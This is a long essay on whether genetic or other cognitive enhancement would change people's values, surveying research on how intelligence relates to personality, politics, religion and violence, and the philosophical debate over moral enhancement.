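On these figures, enhanced people would be somewhat calmer. The questionnaire for negative affect covers guilt and shame as well as fear and hostility, and someone who felt less of all four might be easier to live with but slower to apologise. An overall score can also hide opposite changes in its components. Neuroticism as a whole tends to go with lower intelligence, but *Genetic contributions to two special factors of neuroticism* (Hill, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) linked the genetics of two narrower parts of it, including a tendency to worry, to higher intelligence.

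The calculation assumes that the whole gain comes from a typical sample of the genetic variants that affect intelligence. It also assumes that the genetic correlation reflects what those variants do. Part of the correlation might arise because intelligent people tend to marry contented ones, and part because intelligent people get better jobs and have less to worry about. If their calm comes from being ahead of others, it would fade once everyone had the same enhancement. Genetic correlations also cannot be safely guessed from how traits go together in daily life. The two often match, but according to *Personality Genomics* they can diverge considerably.

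The formula also treats genetic effects as adding up the same way at any distance from the average. That assumption is fairly safe at 2 SDs. If intelligence depended on 10,000 variants, each as likely as a coin toss, the average person would have 5,000 favourable ones and someone 2 SDs higher would have 5,100. Well over a hundred million living people are at that level. But tsvibt wants to create many people 7 SDs above average, a level he estimates one person in a trillion reaches. His essay on downside risks gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who grew to 272 centimetres, had circulation problems and died at 22. The comparison is loose because Wadlow had a hormonal disorder, but it suggests that a body able to cope with a small increase in something can fail when the increase is much larger.

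The side effects that matter most to other people may be the hardest to predict. tsvibt worries that nobody will find a usable genetic score for kindness or wisdom, and that selection for IQ could therefore reduce them without anyone noticing. Agreeableness is the closest trait to kindness that geneticists study on a large scale. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* identified 208 genetic locations linked to neuroticism but only three linked to agreeableness, using samples of between 237,390 and 682,688 people. Parents who wanted to protect their child's kindness by selecting for it would have very little genetic information to use.

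Side effects are the clearest case of value drift, a change in a mind's final values that it did not choose and might not have endorsed beforehand. tsvibt uses "value drift" to mean producing a human-like mind with altered, distorted or alien values. He thinks the danger is much greater with a digital copy of a brain than with methods that start from a living brain. The deep brain structures most involved in values vary more in physiology than the cortex, so they would be harder to model. Engineers might reproduce the reasoning correctly, then fill in the motives with whatever seemed to work.

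### The people who choose it

Even if enhancement changed nobody's values, enhanced people could differ from everyone else because of a selection effect. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that while the technology is new or controversial, its users may be unusually willing to ignore reasons for caution. Adults who enhanced themselves might be reckless, selfish or overconfident. Parents who enhanced their children might be unscrupulous, or keen to enlist them in a cause, and the children could take after their parents through genes or upbringing.

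Tsvibt also describes overconfidence that would come later, from success. People who are used to being more intelligent than everyone around them may become too impressed with their own abilities and stop listening to advice. They may also trust themselves too much to judge when it is all right to break a rule. Even if they are right more often than anyone else, they could still be wrong too often to take large risks on everyone's behalf.

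He thinks many of the reasons on his list, as he presents them, are untrue, misrepresented or wrongly emphasised, though some do give him pause. In the essay on genomic selection, he says that parents willing to go to such trouble are probably especially caring, sane and competent. Both descriptions are guesses about who would choose enhancement. The difference between users and everyone else should shrink if the technology becomes as ordinary as IVF.

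Embryo selection changes the mixture of values in the population without changing any one person's values. If parents implant embryo 4 instead of embryo 7, a different child is born, and she never had other values to lose. Only adults who enhance themselves can lose values they already hold, or try to protect them.

### Would people protect the values they have?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would kill after taking it. The paperclip machine would usually keep its goal for the same reason, and so would almost any mind that judges a change in its values by the values it has now. On this argument, a person who could foresee how an enhancement would change her values would refuse it if it spoiled the ones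 she cared about most.

Gandhi finds the pill easy to refuse because its effect is large and he knows what it is. Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), made the choice harder by offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He might accept, since he would still be very peaceful and could do a great deal of good with the money. But he would then be slightly less reluctant to murder when he considered the next pill, and he might never see a reason to stop. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit in advance, for example by giving a friend something valuable to destroy if he goes past it.

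Most people are in a worse position than Gandhi, because they don't fully know what their values are. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a questionnaire. A trick page then reversed the meaning of two statements, and the researchers asked the participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just marked. If people can miss a reversal on paper within minutes, they could easily miss a slow change in themselves over several years.

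The post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that people can guide how their values change because they can observe their own minds, that values become more stable as introspection improves, and that greater intelligence would help. It concedes that most people never try to guide their values. Greater intelligence might well make someone better at seeing her own motives, but it would also make her better at inventing reasons, as the people with the altered questionnaires did, and she might find it hard to tell which she was doing. Her introspection would also improve only after she had chosen to be enhanced.

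### Choosing a change that nobody can imagine

Even someone who knew her present values perfectly would face a problem raised by the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul describes experiences that teach people something they can't learn any other way and also change the preferences by which they judge the experience. Her main example is having a first child. A couple can read every book on the subject and still not know what loving this child will be like, and once they do, they will care about different things. The usual rule for a rational choice is to compare how good and how likely each outcome would be. The couple can't do that, because they don't know what one of the outcomes would be like, and they have no obvious way to decide whether to judge it by their present or future preferences.

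Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. They compare a radically enhanced person to the first astronauts, many of whom said that seeing the Earth from space had changed their outlook in ways they could not have imagined. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon unable to find a project worth his effort, and struggled with alcohol for years. Later astronauts could read such accounts, but that doesn't seem to have made the experience any less transformative. There are no accounts of what it is like to have an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that some enhancements may be impossible to choose rationally, at least for a person who is choosing by how good her life will be. They don't think governments should ban enhancements for that reason, since parenthood raises the same problem and is not banned.

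How far this applies depends on why someone wants to be enhanced. A father who wants a better mind to find a treatment for his daughter's illness needs to know that he would still care about her, but he doesn't need to know what having that mind would feel like. Whether he would still care depends on the side effects of enhancement and the people he would spend time with afterward, and evidence about both could build up as other people were enhanced first.

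Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, also thinks the lack of forerunners matters more than the transformation itself. People often make transforming choices, such as training as doctors or joining the army, but they have some idea of what will happen to them because they have met doctors and soldiers. He calls such choices aspirations, using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Radical enhancement would be closer to an adventure, like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but with much higher risks. He also notes that most people don't want their values to stay exactly as they are. If earlier generations could have foreseen the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented it, and many people today are glad it happened.

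However, surveys finding that enhanced people are glad of the change could not show that enhancement had left them with good values. Agar emphasises that a person may approve, by her new standards, of a decision that was bad by her old ones. Gandhi, for example, would have had no regrets about the pill once it had taken effect.

The same difficulty affects Blackford's own proposal to start with moderate enhancement and assess the results after each step. Small steps make it easier to catch a bad side effect, but if the people assessing the results are the ones who have just changed, they are in the position of Gandhi considering his next pill. Including unenhanced people in the assessment would help, as would a record of what everyone wanted at the start.

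### What people would want if they knew more

Judging every change by a person's present values would rule out growth, but almost any change could be approved by the values she holds afterward. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed a standard between the two as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest illustration, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, the man wants box B.

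A change in an enhanced person's priorities meets this standard if her earlier self would have approved of it with more knowledge and more time to think. The teacher who moved her money from dogs to hens easily meets it. Someone who feels less guilt because of a genetic side effect probably doesn't, however pleased she is about it, because the change didn't come from anything she learned.

The standard helps less when a person's conclusion depends on the order in which they question their preferences. The woman with three job offers could think faster and still settle on any of the three, depending on which preference she questioned first. Yudkowsky expected this kind of problem and wanted the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, but an individual deciding whether to be enhanced can't wait for such agreement. The standard is also somewhat circular, since thinking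 faster is itself an enhancement. It works only if the imagined thinking leaves the person's motives unchanged, and a real enhancement might change them.

The man who left his quiz team is hard to classify. He did learn that other people were better company for the person he had become. With more time to think, his earlier self might have approved, or might have wanted his friends to be enhanced too.

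## Do more intelligent people have different values?

People differ by more than 60 IQ points, so if intelligence shapes what a person cares about, their values should show some sign of it. For about a century, psychologists have compared intelligence test scores with answers to personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, and with small choices about money. Most of this evidence is indirect because it measures traits and attitudes rather than final values. When a woman agrees on a questionnaire that she goes out of her way to help others, her answer reflects what she cares about, but also how she sees herself and whom she compares herself with.

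Studies usually report these results as correlations, on the same scale as the genetic ones. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence, people who score 1 SD above average on an intelligence test are, on average, 0.2 SD above the mean on that trait. This is a weak link. Height and weight correlate more strongly in adults, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and short, heavy men are still common.

### Curiosity, kindness and callousness

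*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples containing 162,636 people. Most had filled in a questionnaire based on the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Intelligence correlated at 0.17 with openness to experience and at −0.08 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. Its correlations with extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness were all within 0.02 of zero. Correcting for the unreliability of the tests strengthens the first two correlations slightly, to 0.20 and −0.09.

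Openness covers several traits, and enjoyment of ideas had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.25. Willingness to question traditional values came next, at 0.16, while interest in art and attention to feelings were both at 0.06. The clearest difference in personality is therefore that more intelligent people tend to like thinking.

Fear of enhanced people has more to do with kindness, which the researchers found to be almost unrelated to intelligence. The correlation between intelligence and agreeableness was 0.00 in a combined sample of 109,984 people. On the narrower scales of agreeableness, more intelligent people described themselves as very slightly more trusting (0.04) and slightly less altruistic (−0.07), modest (−0.08) and tender-minded (−0.05). A different questionnaire, taken by only 3,044 people, gave a correlation of 0.10 between intelligence and compassion. Since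 the sign depends on the questionnaire, an IQ score is close to useless for guessing how kind someone is.

A third questionnaire has a scale called honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Scores on this scale had a correlation of 0.02 with intelligence among 32,165 people. But about two thirds of them were applying for jobs, and few people admit to being greedy when they apply for a job. Anglim and colleagues found that links between personality and intelligence were generally weaker among job applicants.

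Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones studied a wider range of 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023). They found that some narrow parts of neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness are also noticeably related to particular abilities. Averages for the broad traits can hide such links, so a zero correlation between agreeableness as a whole and ability doesn't mean that every part of agreeableness is unrelated to ability.

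Findings on trust differ when researchers ask about society rather than personality. In *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States*, Carl and Billari (2014) used a national survey question on whether most people can be trusted. People with the highest scores on a short vocabulary test were 34 percentage points more likely to say yes than those with the lowest. This compares the extremes, and the gap may partly reflect experience, since people with high scores tend to live in safer places and have more reliable colleagues. An enhanced person with resentful neighbours might therefore be less trusting.

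Evidence on generosity is weaker. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that those who rated themselves better at maths tended to report more altruism and trust. However, self-rated maths ability is a poor substitute for a test score, and confident people may overrate both their maths and their altruism.

Researchers have also studied how intelligence relates to the "dark triad" of personality traits: psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour; Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate people; and narcissism. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies and found that more intelligent people scored slightly lower on psychopathy, with a correlation of −0.08. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02,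 too small to distinguish from zero, though they come from only a few thousand people.

The negative link between intelligence and psychopathy comes mainly from psychopathy's impulsive and criminal traits. Superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate others seem unrelated to intelligence. This distinction matters because a charming manipulator may gain a position of power, while a reckless person is likely to get caught. Combining the raw data from seven of the studies gave a much stronger correlation of −0.32, but those studies covered only 966 people, with high average psychopathy scores and below-average IQs. On either figure, high intelligence and psychopathy occur together no more often than they would by chance.

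### Patience, religion and politics

Psychologists measure patience with choices such as £50 today or £70 in a year. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay Discounting and Intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found that more intelligent people were less inclined to take the smaller, earlier reward (a correlation of −0.23). They may care more about their future selves, or they may just notice that £70 is an excellent return. Someone behind on the rent has a good reason to take the £50 whatever their intelligence. Greater patience is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than of a change in final values.

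Religious belief shows a link of about the same size. In *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation*, Zuckerman, Li and colleagues (2020) started with 83 studies and kept 62 after removing those with unsuitable measures or designs. They found a correlation between intelligence and religious belief of −0.20 to −0.23 among students and other adults, but only −0.07 among children and teenagers. In studies that measured both belief and practice, such as going to services, intelligence had almost no link with practice. People also go to services for reasons other than belief, such as company, music or family.

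More schooling does not seem to explain the link between higher intelligence and lower religiosity, because the link barely changed when the researchers took account of years of education. A habit of checking first impressions explained part of it, but the researchers measured this habit with trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, and these may be little more than another intelligence test. Zuckerman told PsyPost (*Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship*) that the evidence for the link is very strong but the effect is small, and that intelligence is a fallible guide to whether an individual is religious. The more recent *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* also reports that the direction of the link is largely consistent across studies but its strength varies a great deal.

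Political attitudes have some of the largest correlations with intelligence. Onraet and colleagues (2015) combined 67 studies with 84,017 participants in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-Wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.20 with right-wing attitudes overall, −0.30 with authoritarianism (which includes deference to authority and a wish to punish people who break with convention), −0.28 with ethnocentrism, and −0.13 with conservatism. Onraet's team suggested that rules and stereotypes appeal more to people who find it hard to judge each case separately, because they save mental effort. Jedinger and Burger (2022) found a very small positive correlation, 0.07, between intelligence and fiscally conservative views.

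More intelligent people are not free of prejudice. In *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2016) used a survey of 5,914 Americans' attitudes to many groups. People with high and low cognitive ability scores disliked other groups to a similar degree, but they disliked different groups. Low scorers were colder towards groups that people don't choose to belong to, such as ethnic minorities. High scorers were colder towards groups that they saw as conservative or as having chosen their position, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. Enhanced people might likewise look past ethnic differences but dislike people whose opinions they thought stupid.

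The link between intelligence and politics also depends on time and place. In *Cognitive Ability and Party Affiliation*, Ganzach (2017) found that among Americans born in the 20th century, the later their formative years, the more strongly intelligence was associated with supporting the Democrats over the Republicans. The parties changed between the 1940s and the 1990s, while the nature of human intelligence stayed the same. If intelligence leads people to adopt whatever views their educated contemporaries respect, predicting an enhanced person's politics requires knowing what her contemporaries will think.

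### Is intelligence the cause?

A correlation doesn't show that raising someone's intelligence would change their values. A girl who grows up among books and liberal parents may get both her test scores and her opinions from her home. Values could also affect test scores, since a curious child reads more and so does better on tests of knowledge. If that were the main explanation, love of ideas should be linked more strongly to vocabulary and general knowledge than to solving unfamiliar puzzles. Anglim and colleagues found nearly equal correlations of 0.27 and 0.25, which is some evidence against that explanation.

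Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between homes. If the more intelligent of two sisters tends to be the more liberal, their parents' income or politics can't be the explanation, because the sisters share both. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) compared siblings from families in Minnesota. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions on politics at about 32, so their adult politics could not have affected their scores. The study had complete data for 213 pairs of siblings, some of them adopted.

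In the whole sample, including parents, people who scored 1 SD higher in IQ were 0.35 SD further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26 SD. On authoritarianism, a sibling whose IQ was 1 SD higher scored 0.35 SD lower than the other. The team also describes a study of about 700 Swedish siblings in which comparing people within families barely changed the results.

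Even so, siblings don't share everything. One might have had an inspiring teacher who improved both her reasoning and her opinion of free speech. Edwards and colleagues therefore used polygenic scores for performance on intelligence tests, the same kind of score that embryo-selection companies calculate. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so after accounting for the parents' scores, the remaining variation in children's scores is due to chance at conception, which no teacher can influence. The study also included 248 adoptees born in South Korea, who appear to have been placed with families almost at random, so their genes should not have been systematically related to the politics of their adoptive homes.

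The researchers estimate how much IQ and political views each change with the polygenic score, then divide the change in views by the change in IQ. Suppose that a score 1 SD higher goes with an IQ 0.3 SD higher and views 0.15 SD further left. If the score affects politics only through intelligence, a 1 SD increase in IQ moves views 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 SD to the left. The actual estimates were a 0.54 SD shift to the left and a 0.67 SD decrease in authoritarianism.

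These figures are probably too high. The team calculated that, with parents' scores taken into account, a study of this size had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 SD. When a small study does detect an effect, the estimate is often too large by chance. The estimates also became too uncertain to distinguish from zero once the researchers allowed for education and income, so it is unclear how much of the effect occurs through these two factors.

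With this design, upbringing can't easily explain the whole link, but some other explanations remain possible. Some variants in the score may affect openness directly as well as intelligence, and openness may affect politics. If intelligent people have tended to marry liberals, the score may also include variants that have nothing to do with intelligence. Comparing siblings' actual IQs avoids the marriage problem but not the one about teachers. Since both methods find a link in the same direction, some causal effect on social attitudes seems likely, at least among Minnesotans of this generation.

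Unexpectedly, higher IQ also went with left-wing views on economics, contrary to the earlier studies. Edwards and colleagues speculate that intelligent people who moved left over social issues then adopted their new allies' economic views. People do adopt their party's positions. For example, 37 per cent of Republican activists supported price controls before President Nixon introduced them, and 82 per cent did afterwards. The researchers also mention Rafael Ahlskog's paper *Class background reverses the effect of a polygenic index of cognitive performance on economic ideology*, which tested whether intelligence makes people more alert to the economic interests of their own class and found the reversal described in its title. If he is right, greater intelligence could make a privileged group better at defending its privileges.

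The sibling evidence on religion conflicts. Ganzach and Gotlibovski, in *Intelligence and religiosity*, compared siblings and also followed people over time, and concluded that intelligence strongly reduces religiosity. The Minnesota team found no clear difference between siblings, but its scale mostly measured religious activities, which are only weakly linked to intelligence anyway. Kindness hardly correlates with intelligence, though two opposing effects could be cancelling out. For instance, intelligence might make people more considerate while the success it brings makes them less so.

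### What a large gain would do

Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence, entirely because intelligence affects that value, and each extra IQ point has the same effect. A gain of 2 standard deviations (SDs), or 30 IQ points, would then move the average person's score on that value by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 SD. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread among people with and without the gain, the two distributions overlap by 2Φ(−0.4/2), or about 84 per cent, where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point.

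A randomly chosen enhanced person would score higher than a randomly chosen unenhanced one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were identical. The same calculation for several of the traits above gives the following results.

| Trait or attitude | Correlation with intelligence | Shift after a 2 SD gain | Overlap with unenhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −0.30 | −0.60 SD | 76% |
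| Patience | 0.23 | 0.46 SD | 82% |
| Religious belief | −0.20 | −0.40 SD | 84% |
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.34 SD | 87% |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | −0.16 SD | 94% |
| Self-described altruism | −0.07 | −0.14 SD | 94% |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 0 | 100% |

These estimated shifts are too large if the correlations are only partly causal, and somewhat too small if unreliable tests have weakened them. They also exclude any side effects of the enhancement method. Still, a population with an average IQ of 130 would probably have familiar values. It would be less religious, less deferential and more interested in ideas than everyone else, but about as kind. Most of the variation in values would still be among people within the same group.

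### The highest scores anyone has studied

We can learn little about the most intelligent people from averages for the whole population. The longest-running evidence on them comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. His team found exceptionally able 13-year-olds by giving them the SAT, a university entrance test meant for students several years older. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,037 men and 613 women from the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning, who were by then around 50.

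Many of the participants had done extremely well. About 4 per cent had tenure at a major research university, compared with a tiny fraction of the general population, and together they held 681 patents. But their goals were, on the whole, fairly ordinary. When the researchers asked what made life meaningful, both sexes overwhelmingly put family first.

The men and women differed in what else they valued. On average, the men gave more weight to full-time work, a high income and making an impact, and the women to part-time work, friendships and community. The men reported working about 51 hours a week and the women about 40. The men were also more inclined to think that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than other people's, while the women felt more strongly that nobody should go without life's necessities. Similar sex differences are common among people of average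 ability, so very high ability had not removed them. The men and women were about equally satisfied with their lives.

The study has no comparison group of ordinary 50-year-olds who answered the same questions, so it can't show how much these people's values differ from everyone else's. The researchers also selected them for mathematical ability rather than general intelligence, and all of them grew up in one country when many careers were only just opening to women. The men's belief in their own ideas still deserves attention. It is mild and perhaps often justified, but someone who held it strongly enough could use it to excuse a lot of bad behavior.

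Other studies of gifted people suggest that the correlations remain roughly accurate at this level. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?*, which compares members of the high-IQ society Mensa with the general population, cites a recent meta-analysis in which gifted people scored 0.47 SD higher in openness. If "gifted" means an IQ of 130 or more, gifted people average about 2.4 SDs above the mean in IQ, and a correlation of 0.20 predicts a gap of 0.2 × 2.4, or about 0.48 SD. For neuroticism, the predicted gap is about −0.2 SD, and one comparison of students found −0.26. The agreement may be partly luck, since the studies used different tests and samples, but the results show no sign of a sudden change in personality around 130.

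There is much less evidence above that level. Anglim and colleagues found little sign that any of the relationships they studied curved. But if their samples were typical of the population, only about 220 of the 162,636 people had an IQ above 145, and about five were above 160, too few to reveal a curve that began at 160.

If the relationship stayed linear, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that the 7 SD gain tsvibt hopes for would shift a value by 1.4 SDs and reduce the overlap to 48 per cent. But a linear relationship that fits well over a limited range often fails outside it. For example, tomato plants grow faster with each extra degree between 12 and 25°C, but would die at 50°C.

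The social conditions behind the correlations would change too. Today's highly intelligent people grew up with parents, teachers and friends of more ordinary ability, and they depend on such people for nearly everything. None of the 162,636 people studied had lived without intellectual equals or only among enhanced people.

### The defendants at Nuremberg

Several of the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg, including Hermann Göring, were highly intelligent. Before the main trial in 1945 and 1946, the American army psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the defendants a German version of a standard IQ test, and published the results in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The 21 scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former economics minister. The average was 128, higher than about 97 per cent of the population.

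Schacht was one of three men the court acquitted. The next highest score, 141, was Arthur Seyss-Inquart's. He governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported more than 100,000 Jews, nearly all of them to their deaths. Karl Dönitz scored 138, the same as Göring, and Hans Frank, who ruled much of occupied Poland, scored 130. These men could plan, argue and administer, and several were well educated. Their example shows that high intelligence doesn't make atrocious aims impossible, or even reliably correct them.

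The scores don't show whether or how intelligence affects people's likelihood of joining in atrocities. Gilbert tested men who had risen to the top of a modern state, which is hard to do without considerable ability, and the ministers of a decent government would probably have scored well too. To find out, one would have to start with people of all levels of ability and see who took part. Suppose that people with IQs above 130 were half as likely as others to be willing to serve a murderous regime, but that those who were willing were twenty times as likely to reach its highest offices. They would still be ten times as likely as other people to be tried at Nuremberg.

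## Would greater intelligence make people morally better?

High intelligence did not stop the defendants at Nuremberg from serving a murderous regime, but it could still make most people behave better than they otherwise would. If it doesn't, enhancement would give people more power without changing their motives.

Some philosophers think people would need a separate moral enhancement, an intervention meant to give them better motives or conduct. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defined it by motives alone, saying that people morally enhance themselves if they change in a way they can reasonably expect to improve their motives on the whole. His examples were weakening a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violence. Most people would be better without violent impulses when another driver takes their parking space, though such impulses are occasionally useful,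 as when a bystander sees a man attacking someone in the street.

### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that raising intelligence without improving motives is dangerous. They start from the claim that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, whereas most people never get the chance to save several lives at once. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed.

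They also think that killing someone does more harm than saving someone does good. A man who kills a 30-year-old woman takes away all the years she had left. A lifeguard who saves her from drowning can't take credit for all those years, because she will also need food, doctors and luck to live them.

The next step is that scientific knowledge gives more and more people the power to do enormous harm. In the 1950s only a few governments could have destroyed civilisation. Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons and other technologies to give perhaps millions of people that power during this century, and cognitive enhancement would speed up the science. If one person can cause a catastrophe alone, the risk depends on the worst person with the means to do it, not on the average one. With *n* capable people, each with a probability *p* of trying in a given decade, the chance that at least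 one tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 capable people, 63 per cent with a million, and over 99.9 per cent with ten million.

Cognitive enhancement could increase the number of capable people quickly. Suppose that making a deadly virus takes an IQ of at least 145, which about one person in 740 has. If everyone gained 15 points, everyone now at 130 or above would reach that threshold. They are about one person in 44, or 17 times as many. But the same gain would produce 17 times as many people able to design a vaccine.

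The remaining premise is that moral motivation does not grow with intellect. Persson and Savulescu think that human sympathy evolved in small groups and is still weak towards strangers and future generations. Knowing more doesn't fix this, because people often fail to do what they believe they should. They conclude that humanity urgently needs biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they argued that a safe and effective method should be compulsory.

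Critics have often thought they want to halt cognitive enhancement until such a method exists. They deny this and say they want to pursue both, since finding such a method would itself take a great deal of science.

### Is better reasoning enough?

The philosopher John Harris rejects most of this argument. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he denies that harming is easier than helping. He cites a passenger on a flight to Detroit in December 2009 who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people aboard. He also cites the vaccination campaign that ended smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions.

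Persson and Savulescu reply that the passenger could save the plane only because someone else had put it in danger, and that few people ever find themselves in his position. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide effort, while someone with a stolen sample could start a new epidemic much faster. They are right about what one person can ordinarily do, but the danger to a society also depends on how much effort goes into attack and defence, and far more people work on preventing epidemics than on causing them. Whether defence can keep up varies by technology, so this premise remains in dispute.

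Harris's more important objection is that better reasoning is the main way to improve conduct. He thinks that racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs and careless generalisation, and is not a gut reaction like the fear of spiders. Education and clearer thinking can therefore reduce it, and he believes they have done so over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but suspect that much tolerance is superficial and disappears when resources run short. They cite the killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also doubt that better reasoning can help people who already know what is right and don't do it.

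Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. He thinks freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and fears that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, there would be no virtue in behaving well. He also doubts that a drug could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as horror at torture. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu answer that greater sympathy would only make people respond more strongly to reasons for helping, as kind people already do. Nobody thinks a kind woman is less free than a callous one. Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that friendly motives are not enough, because being good means choosing on the basis of evidence and argument. He may be right, but he doesn't explain why greater intelligence would motivate people to act on their conclusions.

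His argument is stronger when it comes to accidents. He shares the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that, in a connected world, foolish people could kill as many by mistake as malicious people could on purpose. A more capable laboratory technician is less likely to mislabel a vial, whatever her motives.

Moral enhancement would also have to be extremely effective to remove the danger. In the example with ten million capable people, halving each person's probability of attempting a catastrophe would only lower the overall chance from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Harris similarly objects that Persson and Savulescu want to eliminate a risk with a treatment that would at best reduce malevolence.

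Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that humanity may need cognitive enhancement to survive. Her main example is climate change, which more able scientists might find a way to reverse. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton answers that the gain is small only for people whose lives already go well, and that a farmer whose crops keep failing could gain a great deal.

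Climate change only partly supports her argument. Better batteries would help, but much of the difficulty is that people don't want to pay now to protect strangers later, which is the weakness that worries Persson and Savulescu. A new natural disease would suit her argument better, because almost everyone would want a cure and the main obstacle would be finding one.

Nobody has yet developed a working moral enhancement. Early hopes centred on the hormone oxytocin. *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005) reported an experiment in which it seemed to make people more willing to trust a stranger with money. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck and colleagues, 2020) tested several times as many people and found no overall effect. If a large cognitive enhancement arrives in the next few decades, it will probably come without a moral one. Enhanced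 people's conduct would then depend partly on how intelligence alone affects behaviour.

### Rising test scores and falling violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that greater intelligence may already have made people behave better. Average IQ test scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the 20th century, with especially large gains on abstract puzzles. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker suggested that people who are used to abstract thinking find it easier to set aside their own point of view and ask whether a rule would seem fair to someone else. He called the possible result a "moral Flynn effect", after James Flynn, who documented the rise in scores.

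The journalist Ronald Bailey used similar figures against Persson and Savulescu in the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*. England's annual murder rate fell from about 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times, while wealth and knowledge grew enormously. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and wars between countries became rarer from the 1950s. These figures support Bailey's limited conclusion that a general rise in intelligence does not inevitably lead to more violence.

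The fact that violence fell as IQ scores rose doesn't show that rising intelligence caused the fall. Any two things that change steadily over a century will appear connected, and policing, courts, wealth and schooling changed over the same period. The timing is also wrong. According to the criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose data Bailey uses, the English murder rate had fallen below 2 per 100,000 by the eighteenth century, long before IQ tests existed. Between 1960 and 1980, Americans' scores kept rising, but their murder rate doubled. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, found that scores fell among Norwegian men born after 1975, yet Norway's murder rate has not risen.

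Comparisons between brothers provide better evidence. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the conscription test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men to criminal records. Men with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Between full brothers the link was weaker by nearly half, but it did not disappear. Intelligence therefore probably prevents some violence, perhaps because more able boys do better at school and foresee more of the consequences, though they may also be better at avoiding arrest.

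Even if greater intelligence greatly reduced everyday violence, that would not answer Persson and Savulescu's argument, which concerns the rare person who wants to kill millions. The danger from such people could grow even as stabbings became rarer. Persson and Savulescu point out that wars have become less frequent, but a single one could now end life on Earth.

### Do people act on their moral reasoning?

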